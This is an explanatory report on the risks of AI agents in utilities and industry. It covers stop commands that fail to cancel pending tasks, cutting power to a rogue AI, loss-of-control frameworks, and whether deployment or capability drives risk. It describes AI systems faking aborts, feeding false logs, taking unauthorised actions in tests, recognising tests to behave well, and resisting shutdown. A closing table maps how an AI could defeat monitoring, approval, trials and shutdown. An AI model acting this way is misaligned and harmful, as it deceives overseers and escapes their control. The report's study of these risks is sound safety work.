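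In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The employees' union objected that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August the bank apologised and let the employees keep their jobs. It could reverse the decision easily because most of the people it needed were still there.

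In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company had to start recruiting people for customer service again. The AI still handled about two thirds of enquiries, so Klarna took back only part of the work. It didn't publish what this cost.

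The American property company Zillow bought houses at prices based largely on its own models' predictions, intending to resell them. In November 2021 it closed its home-buying business, after writing down the value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter, and cut about a quarter of its staff. Switching off the models cost little, but Zillow had already bought houses for too much. It stopped buying them instead of returning the decision to people.

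Companies have little reason to publicize taking back control, so these three cases are a poor guide to how often owners do it. All three also involve consumer businesses, so they reveal little about what it would cost a chemical plant.

Other technical systems come to depend on the AI. Once a maintenance agent's work orders feed the stock system, the staff rota and the inspection calendar, removing the agent disrupts all three. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, notes that one outage or model change can alter many workflows at once. Google's cooling system avoided much of this problem because the older controls remained in place.

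The volume of work can also grow beyond what people could handle. Robodebt sent out as many notices in a week as officials had previously checked files in a year, so matching that rate with human investigators would have taken about 52 times as much of their time. The government could have sent fewer notices instead. But a freight broker that slows down loses customers who now expect a quote in two seconds, and a grid operator can't balance supply and demand less often.

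### Utilities that come to depend on AI

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that time for inexpensive remedies is running out. They expect AI to gradually replace workers in power, water, transport and communications, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They want owners and governments to add safeguards now, before changing direction becomes too expensive.

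Pendleton and colleagues draw a comparison with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They also point out that AI depends on electricity, water and telecommunications, which increasingly depend on AI. A blackout could therefore disable the AI that operators were relying on to restore power.

The internet comparison is good evidence that utilities connect systems first and pay for security later. It is weaker evidence that safeguards eventually become impossible to add, since utilities have spent decades adding protection to systems that were already online. Adding safeguards late may just be expensive. And as long as most utilities use AI mainly to forecast demand and plan maintenance, they can still go back to working without it at modest cost.

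New York's regulators have the same worry. They warned of a "growing dependency" in their 17 September order telling utilities to list their uses of AI, according to Utility Dive. The order only opens an inquiry, though news reports called it an audit. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, reports that more utilities are using AI for work such as facility inspections. A utility can stop using AI to inspect substations if it still employs enough inspectors to do the work.

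The commission needs more than one list to see whether dependency is growing, and The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes utilities reporting twice a year. The commission would learn more if it also asked how long each utility could operate without each system, and when the utility last tried to.

### Stop commands and queued tasks

An operator may press stop and wrongly believe that the AI has stopped. For example, an agent at a water company might schedule a pump to start at 2 a.m., ask a second agent to raise the chlorine dose, and email a work order to a contractor. If the operator then stops the first agent, all three things will still happen, because the scheduler, the second agent and the contractor already have their instructions. The consultant Gleb Tsipursky argues in Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must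 Reach Every Pending Task* that a stop command must also cancel these pending tasks.

Much of the software that companies use to build agents does not do this reliably. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested six such frameworks. Five had a feature that holds an action until a person approves it, and in all five another branch of the same job could act during the pause. At the water company, an operator could be deciding whether to reject a new chlorine dose while a parallel task changed the flow of the water to be treated. In the tests, some tasks also kept running after they were cancelled or reached a time limit, and some actions happened twice when the software replayed an interrupted job.

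*Airlock* (2026) compares how common agent software handles cancellation. The CrewAI framework has time and step limits but no stop command. In A2A, a protocol that agents use to give one another tasks, the operator has to cancel tasks one at a time, and success is not guaranteed. In MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools, the recipient of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

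The message on the screen can be wrong too. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), researchers interrupted a 30-second command three times. Each time, the program immediately reported that the command had been aborted, but it ran to the end and took effect. An operator who believed such a message after interrupting a chlorine pump might start the dose again and double it.

Tsipursky (2026), in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes a drill in which an employee gives an agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a queued account update and a pending message to a vendor, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then checks, without relying on the agent's dashboard, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials stopped working, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded all of this. He also wants an agent's credentials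 to expire at a set time, and the same limits to apply to any task it delegates, so that access ends even if the stop command fails.

A stronger remedy is a gate outside the agent that every action has to pass through. *Stop Means Stop* describes one, called SoundGate, which blocks any action still queued after a cancellation. It stopped every violation measured in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each action. The gate is a hard limit only if no action can bypass it, and it can't recall an email that the contractor has already read. Stopping halfway can also be dangerous, for example if the agent has closed one valve but not yet opened the next. The water company therefore needs both a way to stop the agent and a safe state for the plant to go to.

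### Cutting the power

American officials could not quickly and legally cut off an AI's electricity, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026). People often suggest doing this when an AI won't stop. The paper is about *loss of control*, in which people can no longer effectively direct, correct or stop an AI. It places a power cut last of six steps because that step is the costliest and least precise.

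| Step | Who would take it | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice the problem | Developer or deployer | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Disconnect it or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on hardware the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the site | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or has lost control of its own systems |
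| Force others to disconnect it | Network companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI runs abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs the agent in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and feeds the firm false logs. The model's developer can't shut the agent down because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

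Officials would first have to find the data centre running the system. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so there are more possible sites, and they are smaller and less conspicuous. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be a court order. Cutting grid power would be a weak fallback, since data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events stayed on using backup power on site.

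Some data centres will hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that plan to generate most of their own power, with an announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. In July 2026 a small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators.

Suppose it takes two days to get a court order to cut an AI agent's power, and the backup generators have enough diesel for two more. Cutting the power works only if the agent needs more than four days to copy itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device, and that cutting the power would probably fail to stop them. They also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who may order a shutdown and including too little on how to carry it out.

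It is much easier for the owner of a distillation column to take back control from an ordinary faulty controller than from an AI agent, because the controller doesn't hide credentials and the owner can disconnect it without asking a court. But cutting the power to stop one agent in a shared data centre would affect every customer there, possibly including a water company that had never tested its fallback.

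### Paying for a way back

Manual drills are probably the cheapest protection. If 20 operators each run a column by hand for four hours a month, the drills take 960 hours a year, about half of one full-time job. If the operators take turns, the column is also under manual control for 11 per cent of the year, and the owner loses about that share of the AI's savings. Practising on a simulator avoids this loss, but a simulator may not reproduce faults in the real equipment, such as a sticking valve.

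The drills should include bad conditions. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI in infrastructure copes poorly with cascading failures and crises outside its training. Operators also need to know what counts as success. In 2024 PCAST, a council of science advisers to the US president, called for goals that define the minimum level of essential services. A water company could use such a goal as the pass mark for a day without AI.

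Keeping enough staff costs more. Five people at $100,000 each cost $500,000 a year, or $5 million over ten years. This would still be worthwhile for the owner in the opening example, because being able to go back was worth $10.4 million. But after several good years, a manager will see five people waiting for a failure that hasn't happened, and may cut their posts when everyone's manual skills are at their weakest.

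Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the AI or its settings. It does not undo physical effects, such as chlorine already in the pipes. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends keeping old versions of models, prompts and policies, and practising restoration. It also treats getting a service running again and establishing that its decisions are trustworthy as separate steps, and the second may take longer. An owner should test the rollback on harmless tasks first, because some agent frameworks restore a saved state and then repeat the steps that came after it.

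A second supplier helps if the first one fails, raises its prices or withdraws its model. Suppose each supplier is unavailable 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable at once 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each supplier's failures come from a cloud service that they share, both are unavailable about 0.5 per cent of the time, or 44 hours a year. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that suppliers who look separate may rely on the same model or cloud.

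Who pays for standby staff depends on the market. Keeping the five operators would cost a water company with 500,000 customers a dollar per customer per year, which it could add to bills if its regulator allowed it. A freight broker with standby staff has higher costs than a rival without them, so it has the same reason to drop the staff as it had to drop human approval.

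## Whether the deployment or the model's capability determines the risk

One view is that the risk depends mostly on the deployment. A language model that drafts letters for a water company can do little harm, but the same model could poison a town if it controlled the chlorine pumps. A company that pays for interlocks, drills and standby staff takes this view, because it assumes they will limit the damage whatever goes wrong inside the AI. The opposing view is that the model's capability matters most, because safeguards hold only against an AI too weak to get around them. If so, the water company's safety depends on the developer and whoever regulates it.

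### Criticality, access and permissions

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) says the danger depends partly on the setting, including how critical the operation is and what access and permissions the AI has. Criticality affects how bad the consequences of a failure can be, and access and permissions affect how many of those consequences the AI can cause. A water company can't make drinking water less critical, but it can change an agent's permissions in an afternoon.

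*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, turns these factors into a procedure. If the water company wanted an agent to set the chlorine dose, it would start with the *deployment context*, meaning the task and its setting. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, military uses and AI research as high-stakes. The company would therefore have to work out what else could fail if the agent failed, such as treatment at a dialysis clinic that has to filter the chlorine out.

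Next the company would check whether the task needs each channel the agent can use, and what else that channel makes possible. An email account for sending daily reports also lets the agent instruct a contractor or reset a password. If the agent needs email, the company can limit it to two addresses. The company would then cut the agent's other permissions to the minimum for the task, and reduce human oversight only where the benefit outweighs the risk.

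Stix and colleagues concentrate on these outside factors because researchers don't yet understand well which capabilities and tendencies of a model lead to a loss of control, whereas anyone with the right login can check what an account is allowed to do. That is a good practical reason to start with the account's permissions, but it isn't evidence that the model's capabilities matter less.

People also use "loss of control" for very different events. In the International AI Safety Report, it means having no clear path to regaining control, while in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the loss need not be irreversible. Stix and colleagues plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by the severity of the harm and how hard it was to interrupt, and they propose three degrees of loss of control. The last column of this table adds examples, two of them from earlier sections.

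| Degree | Harm | Can people contain it? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Yes, fairly easily | The agent that deleted PocketOS's database |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | The hypothetical cyber agent that breaks into hospitals and utilities |
| Strict loss of control | As severe as possible, such as human extinction | No | A hostile AI takeover that nobody survives |

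The last two rows are far apart, and a permanent loss of control that people survived would not fit well in either. The playbook leaves out gradual disempowerment because it is so uncertain.

Stix and colleagues expect society to reach what they call a *state of vulnerability*, in which advanced AI systems have, or could acquire on their own, enough capability, access and permissions to cause a loss of control. Only a trigger would be missing, which could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They expect this because AI keeps improving and because firms and governments have growing reasons to use it in riskier places. Once society reaches that state, they think it is highly likely to face a loss-of-control threat eventually. Even if researchers solved alignment completely, nobody could rule out malfunctions.

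Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, but a simple calculation illustrates their reasoning. If a trigger has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, the chance of at least one is 39 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over 100. Their conclusion that it will happen "eventually" therefore depends heavily on a long time span and on the assumption that society stays vulnerable throughout. They want governments and companies to prevent a trigger from causing damage for as long as the vulnerability lasts, through testing, constant monitoring, emergency plans and rules on which deployments are acceptable. This would be hard for organisations that let their safeguards decay within a few years.

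### Hazards with no broken part

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, offer a more detailed way to look for danger in a deployment. They took methods that engineers use in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing, and applied them to a typical AI company that lets a coding agent work on its own software. One of these methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if every part works. It has four steps:

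1. List the losses the company would find unacceptable, and the states of the system, called hazards, that could lead to them.
2. Map who controls what, and what information each controller gets back. In this case, safety staff and a software engineer both control the agent, and the agent changes the code.
3. For each command, ask how it could be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when they shouldn't, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late.
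4. Work out why that might happen.

The safety staff's command to shut down an agent can come too late even when every component works and every employee follows the procedure. For example, the monitoring may raise the alarm on time, but the company's rules require another manager to agree, and that manager is in a meeting. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help generate about 250 such scenarios, which they grouped into about 30 types.

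They identify eight hazards, and three of them show how much depends on the deployment.

An agent has excess permissions when it can do more than its task requires. Removing a permission may not fix this, because the agent may still hold a login token that the system issued before the change.

An agent can act faster than people can notice and intervene. Carlucci and colleagues estimate from companies' public documents that a person reviews a suspicious session about half an hour after it ends. An agent that acts every five seconds could take another 360 actions in that time.

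Other systems now depend on the agent, so the company can't shut it down or return to an earlier version without causing damage.

A company could have all three problems with a mediocre model, and could fix them without changing the model. Tests of the model alone would not reveal any of them. Carlucci and colleagues also found that the safety rules AI companies publish name someone who can authorise a wider deployment, but nobody who can order a narrower one. The companies may well have given someone that authority without saying so.

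Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether any company actually has these hazards, because they worked from public documents. They also acknowledge that they give no probabilities and that other analysts using the same method would probably produce a somewhat different list.

### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position with a different argument. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they split the fear of losing control into two steps. First, an AI's growing capability gives it power, meaning influence over the world. Then that power lets it escape human control. Many people who worry about superintelligence consider the first step almost impossible to prevent, so they work on making sure that a very powerful AI would not want to harm anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step. They think people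 can keep a capable AI from gaining power by limiting its access, just as a skilled chemist can't blow up a plant unless someone hires her and lets her into the control room.

They also rely on the expectation that owners will try an AI on less critical tasks first. This is a good argument when the faults are accidental. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new AI has a fault that spoils one task in 100. If it then completes 1,000 minor tasks without a mistake, the chance that it has the fault falls to about 1 in 440,000. But suppose the 5 per cent is instead the chance that the AI is misaligned and knows to behave well until it controls something important. A misaligned AI would also complete the 1,000 tasks perfectly, so the chance would still be 5 per cent.

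A model's ability to do this depends partly on whether it can recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This makes a clean test record less reassuring, though it doesn't mean that the models were hiding hostile aims. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem, which developers can study and defend against like any other. They may be right, but the safety of a deployment would then depend on solving a problem inside the model.

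### One fault in three deployments

An illustrative calculation shows how much the deployment can matter when a fault is accidental. An AI at a plant makes 100 decisions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong, or 3.65 errors a year. The model and its error rate are the same in every row.

| Deployment | What happens to the errors | Expected loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI advises | People catch 90 per cent, and each of the others costs $1 million | $0.37 million |
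| The AI acts alone within hard limits | Nobody catches any, but the limits cap the damage from each at $50,000 | $0.18 million |
| The AI acts alone without limits | One in ten costs $20 million, and the others cost nothing | $7.3 million |

Removing the limits makes the same fault 40 times as expensive. A regulator that looked only at the model would miss this difference completely.

The hard limits also protect the plant better than human approval does, even though they let every error through. People would have to catch 95 per cent of the errors to match the limits, and they would probably catch far fewer. If they caught only 13.6 per cent, as the testers who approved Claude Code's commands did, the expected loss in the first row would be about $3.2 million.

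Limits can also fail. If a failed limit costs the plant $2 million per error, the average loss in the last row, the limits have to hold about 97 per cent of the time to do as well as reviewers who catch 90 per cent of errors. An independent interlock that technicians test regularly should easily be that reliable, but a spending cap that the agent's own account can edit probably won't be.

All of this assumes that the errors are accidents. Suppose the limits cover 99 per cent of the harmful commands the AI could send. Only one accidental error in 100 involves a command they don't cover, so the expected loss rises only from $0.18 million to $0.25 million a year. A misaligned AI that had found the uncovered commands would use them every time, and could choose the one that costs $20 million, about as much as 80 years of accidents. Human approval has the same weakness, because such an AI could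 wait until a reviewer had already approved 50 requests and was barely reading them.

How much good limits help depends on what the AI is trying to do and whether it is capable enough to find the gaps in them.

### Taking control that nobody gave

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extend this worry to superintelligent AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train a model until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims, and that many different aims can produce a good score. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar supplies energy, but people used their intelligence to invent sweeteners that supply none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to end up with aims at least as far from what its developers wanted, which would give it a reason to take resources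 from people and to stop them from switching it off.

Such an AI would not have to wait for people to give it control. If it could communicate, it could earn or steal money, hire people who didn't know who they were working for, and break into computers. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which method it would choose. An amateur playing against a chess program similarly can't predict its moves but can predict who will win. On this argument, the water company's permissions describe what the agent is supposed to do, and the agent needs to find only one thing it can do that they don't allow.

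They also argue that trial and error will fail once an AI is strong enough to escape. Developers can find and correct faults in a weaker AI, but a mistake with a stronger one may be permanent, so methods tried only on weak systems would have to work the first time on a strong one. Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which AI gradually earns trust, does not resolve this problem unless success with weaker systems is a reliable guide to stronger ones.

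The chess comparison leaves out starting resources, which for an AI depend largely on its deployment. A grandmaster with only a king can't beat an amateur who has all the pieces. In the physical world an AI would also need materials, time and experiments, some of which it couldn't speed up by thinking harder. Other people might be using AI systems to look for it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence isn't confined to the board, since it can talk to the other player. The disagreement is therefore about how far intelligence can make up for a bad starting position, and nobody can settle that by experiment before building a superintelligence.

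The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why AI might not start at a disadvantage. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the danger into six claims, and he gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| By 2070, developers can build and afford AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
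| It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power against people's wishes than to build a misaligned version that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the AI that people deploy seeks power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost its power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these numbers gives about 5 per cent, and in 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The first claim looks much more likely now than it did in 2021. If it were certain and the other numbers stayed the same, the result would be about 8 per cent. The numbers are judgements, and halving any two of them would cut the result to a quarter.

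Carlsmith's third and fourth claims are about deployment, and he gives several reasons why people might deploy a misaligned AI. It could be useful and profitable, and most of the harm could fall on others. If a hundred organisations can build such a system, only one has to be reckless or overconfident enough to deploy it. The AI may also understand that it will get more influence if it seems trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to refuse power to capable AI, but Carlsmith describes why some people won't. On the drift view, an organisation can also hand over that power without noticing.

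Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, raises both worries. He thinks AI agents smarter than any person could exist within a couple of years, possibly with drives that differ from those of any human overseer and "capabilities we can’t effectively constrain". He also thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. His view is worth hearing because he worked at one of these companies, but his timeline is a forecast.

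### Incidents in which access and capability combined

Some of what Yudkowsky and Soares describe no longer requires a superintelligence. AI systems have reached industrial equipment in security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' real systems after a mistake connected a supposedly closed test to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of another test, by the UK's AI Security Institute.

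These incidents depended on both the deployment and the models' capability, so they can't show that either one matters more. The models had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, and better settings would probably have prevented all of the incidents. But a model from 2022 with the same access would have achieved very little.

The four misconfigured tests are evidence that a deployer may not know what access its AI has. The people in charge wrongly believed that the models had no internet connection. An organisation that makes this mistake with a weak model may never find out.

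### METR's review of Anthropic's models

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and the companies that build them, provides the best outside evidence on what currently keeps the risk low. It reviewed the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) that catastrophic harm from misaligned Claude models was unlikely.

Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped its notice. It also points to its safeguards. It considers them "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown misalignment that is always present. Anthropic therefore relies less on the deployment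 in the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

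Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and METR says the company's feedback changed none of the conclusions. A closer look at the safeguards might have changed METR's opinion of them in either direction.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) cites the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 as a reason to consider the risk low. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR based part of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. That is decent evidence about common accidents, but it provides little evidence about an AI that is waiting for a better opportunity.

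Outside reviewers did not think Anthropic's controls were the main thing keeping people safe, even though AI companies have more control over how they use their own models than any water company will ever have. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the deployment determines the risk. Safeguards that keep the risk low do so for as long as they last, but if the risk is low because the model's capability is limited, it may rise with the next model.

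The protection that comes from models' limited capability may already be running out in one area, the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR had much more access for this review, including extensive private data.

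However, METR was assessing the risk of catastrophe from models that work inside an AI company. We can't infer from its judgement whether a learned controller will ruin a batch of butadiene.

### The point at which limits stop protecting

The two cases become easier to compare if one separates what an AI has from what it could get. Let G be the worst damage an AI can do with the access and permissions people have given it, and T the worst it can do with access it is able to take. Then

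worst damage = the larger of G and T

For the controller at Yokkaichi, T is practically zero. It can't want or find anything beyond its two valves. A more capable version would hold the liquid level more steadily but be no better at escaping. For narrow controllers and predictive models, then, the deployment determines nearly all of the risk, and the argument about superintelligence doesn't apply.

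General-purpose agents are different because they may be able to reach systems they were never meant to use. Suppose the water company caps its agent's spending at $50,000 (G), but the agent could exploit an old server to reach a payment system holding $5 million (T). Lowering the cap to $10,000 would not change the worst case, but moving the payment system to a separate network would greatly reduce the risk. The deployment still matters, but the company has to consider what the agent could reach as well as what it is supposed to reach.

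Yudkowsky and Soares in effect claim that, for a superintelligence, T is enormous wherever the AI starts. Once T no longer depends on deployment choices, those choices stop protecting people. An AI would need several abilities to reach that point.

| Protection | Ability that would defeat it |
| --- | --- |
| Narrow permissions | Finding passwords or software flaws that give it more |
| Human approval | Persuading people, or making a harmful action look routine |
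| Monitoring | Working out what the monitors miss |
| Trials on minor tasks | Recognising a trial and behaving well until it ends |
| Shutdown | Running copies that the owner can't find or reach |
| A mechanical limit, such as a relief valve | Getting a person or a robot to alter the equipment |

Current models have some of these abilities some of the time. The Anthropic incidents involved the first, and Bengio and colleagues' finding about tests concerns part of the fourth. An AI that is good at one of them may still fail at the next and be detected. If it had a 50 per cent chance of defeating each of the six protections, and the chances were independent, it would defeat all six less than 2 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, it would do so 53 per cent of the time. A fairly ordinary improvement in each ability could therefore take an AI from almost always failing to succeeding more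 than half the time, and there might be little warning before it did.

Even a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt is too high if nobody reacts to the failed attempts. If an agent made 100 attempts, each with a slightly under 2 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 80 per cent of the time. Whether the organisation investigates the first failed attempt or fixes only the route the agent used could matter more than any single safeguard.

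The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Neither recommends giving an agent wide access that it doesn't need. Stix and colleagues include capability in their definition of vulnerability, and warn that future systems might manipulate users into granting them more access and permissions. Carlucci and colleagues list eight hazards, one of which is that safeguards don't match what the model can do. They describe how this could happen overnight, when a company upgrades its model but keeps monitors tuned to the old one. The permissions, staff and procedures would not have changed. They also note that one of their methods assumes people and systems are doing their best, and would not cover an agent that deliberately evaded its monitors.

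Carlsmith's argument depends on somebody deploying the dangerous AI. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on deployment least, but even they accept that developers can correct a system while it is still too weak to escape.

The two sides disagree about what people should do as models approach the point where limits fail. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI because they don't believe anyone will recognise that point soon enough. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, and think such drastic measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk support Yudkowsky and Soares on one point, that a company could fail to recognise when to stop, but don't show how far away that point is.

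The level of capability at which a model can get around its restrictions also differs between deployments. It is probably lowest in AI laboratories, where Carlucci and colleagues describe coding agents that can read the code of their own safeguards and are technically able to try to change it. A chlorine pump, by contrast, can have a mechanical stop that no software can move. The stop would still limit the dose even if the model could get around every restriction in the laboratory that built it.
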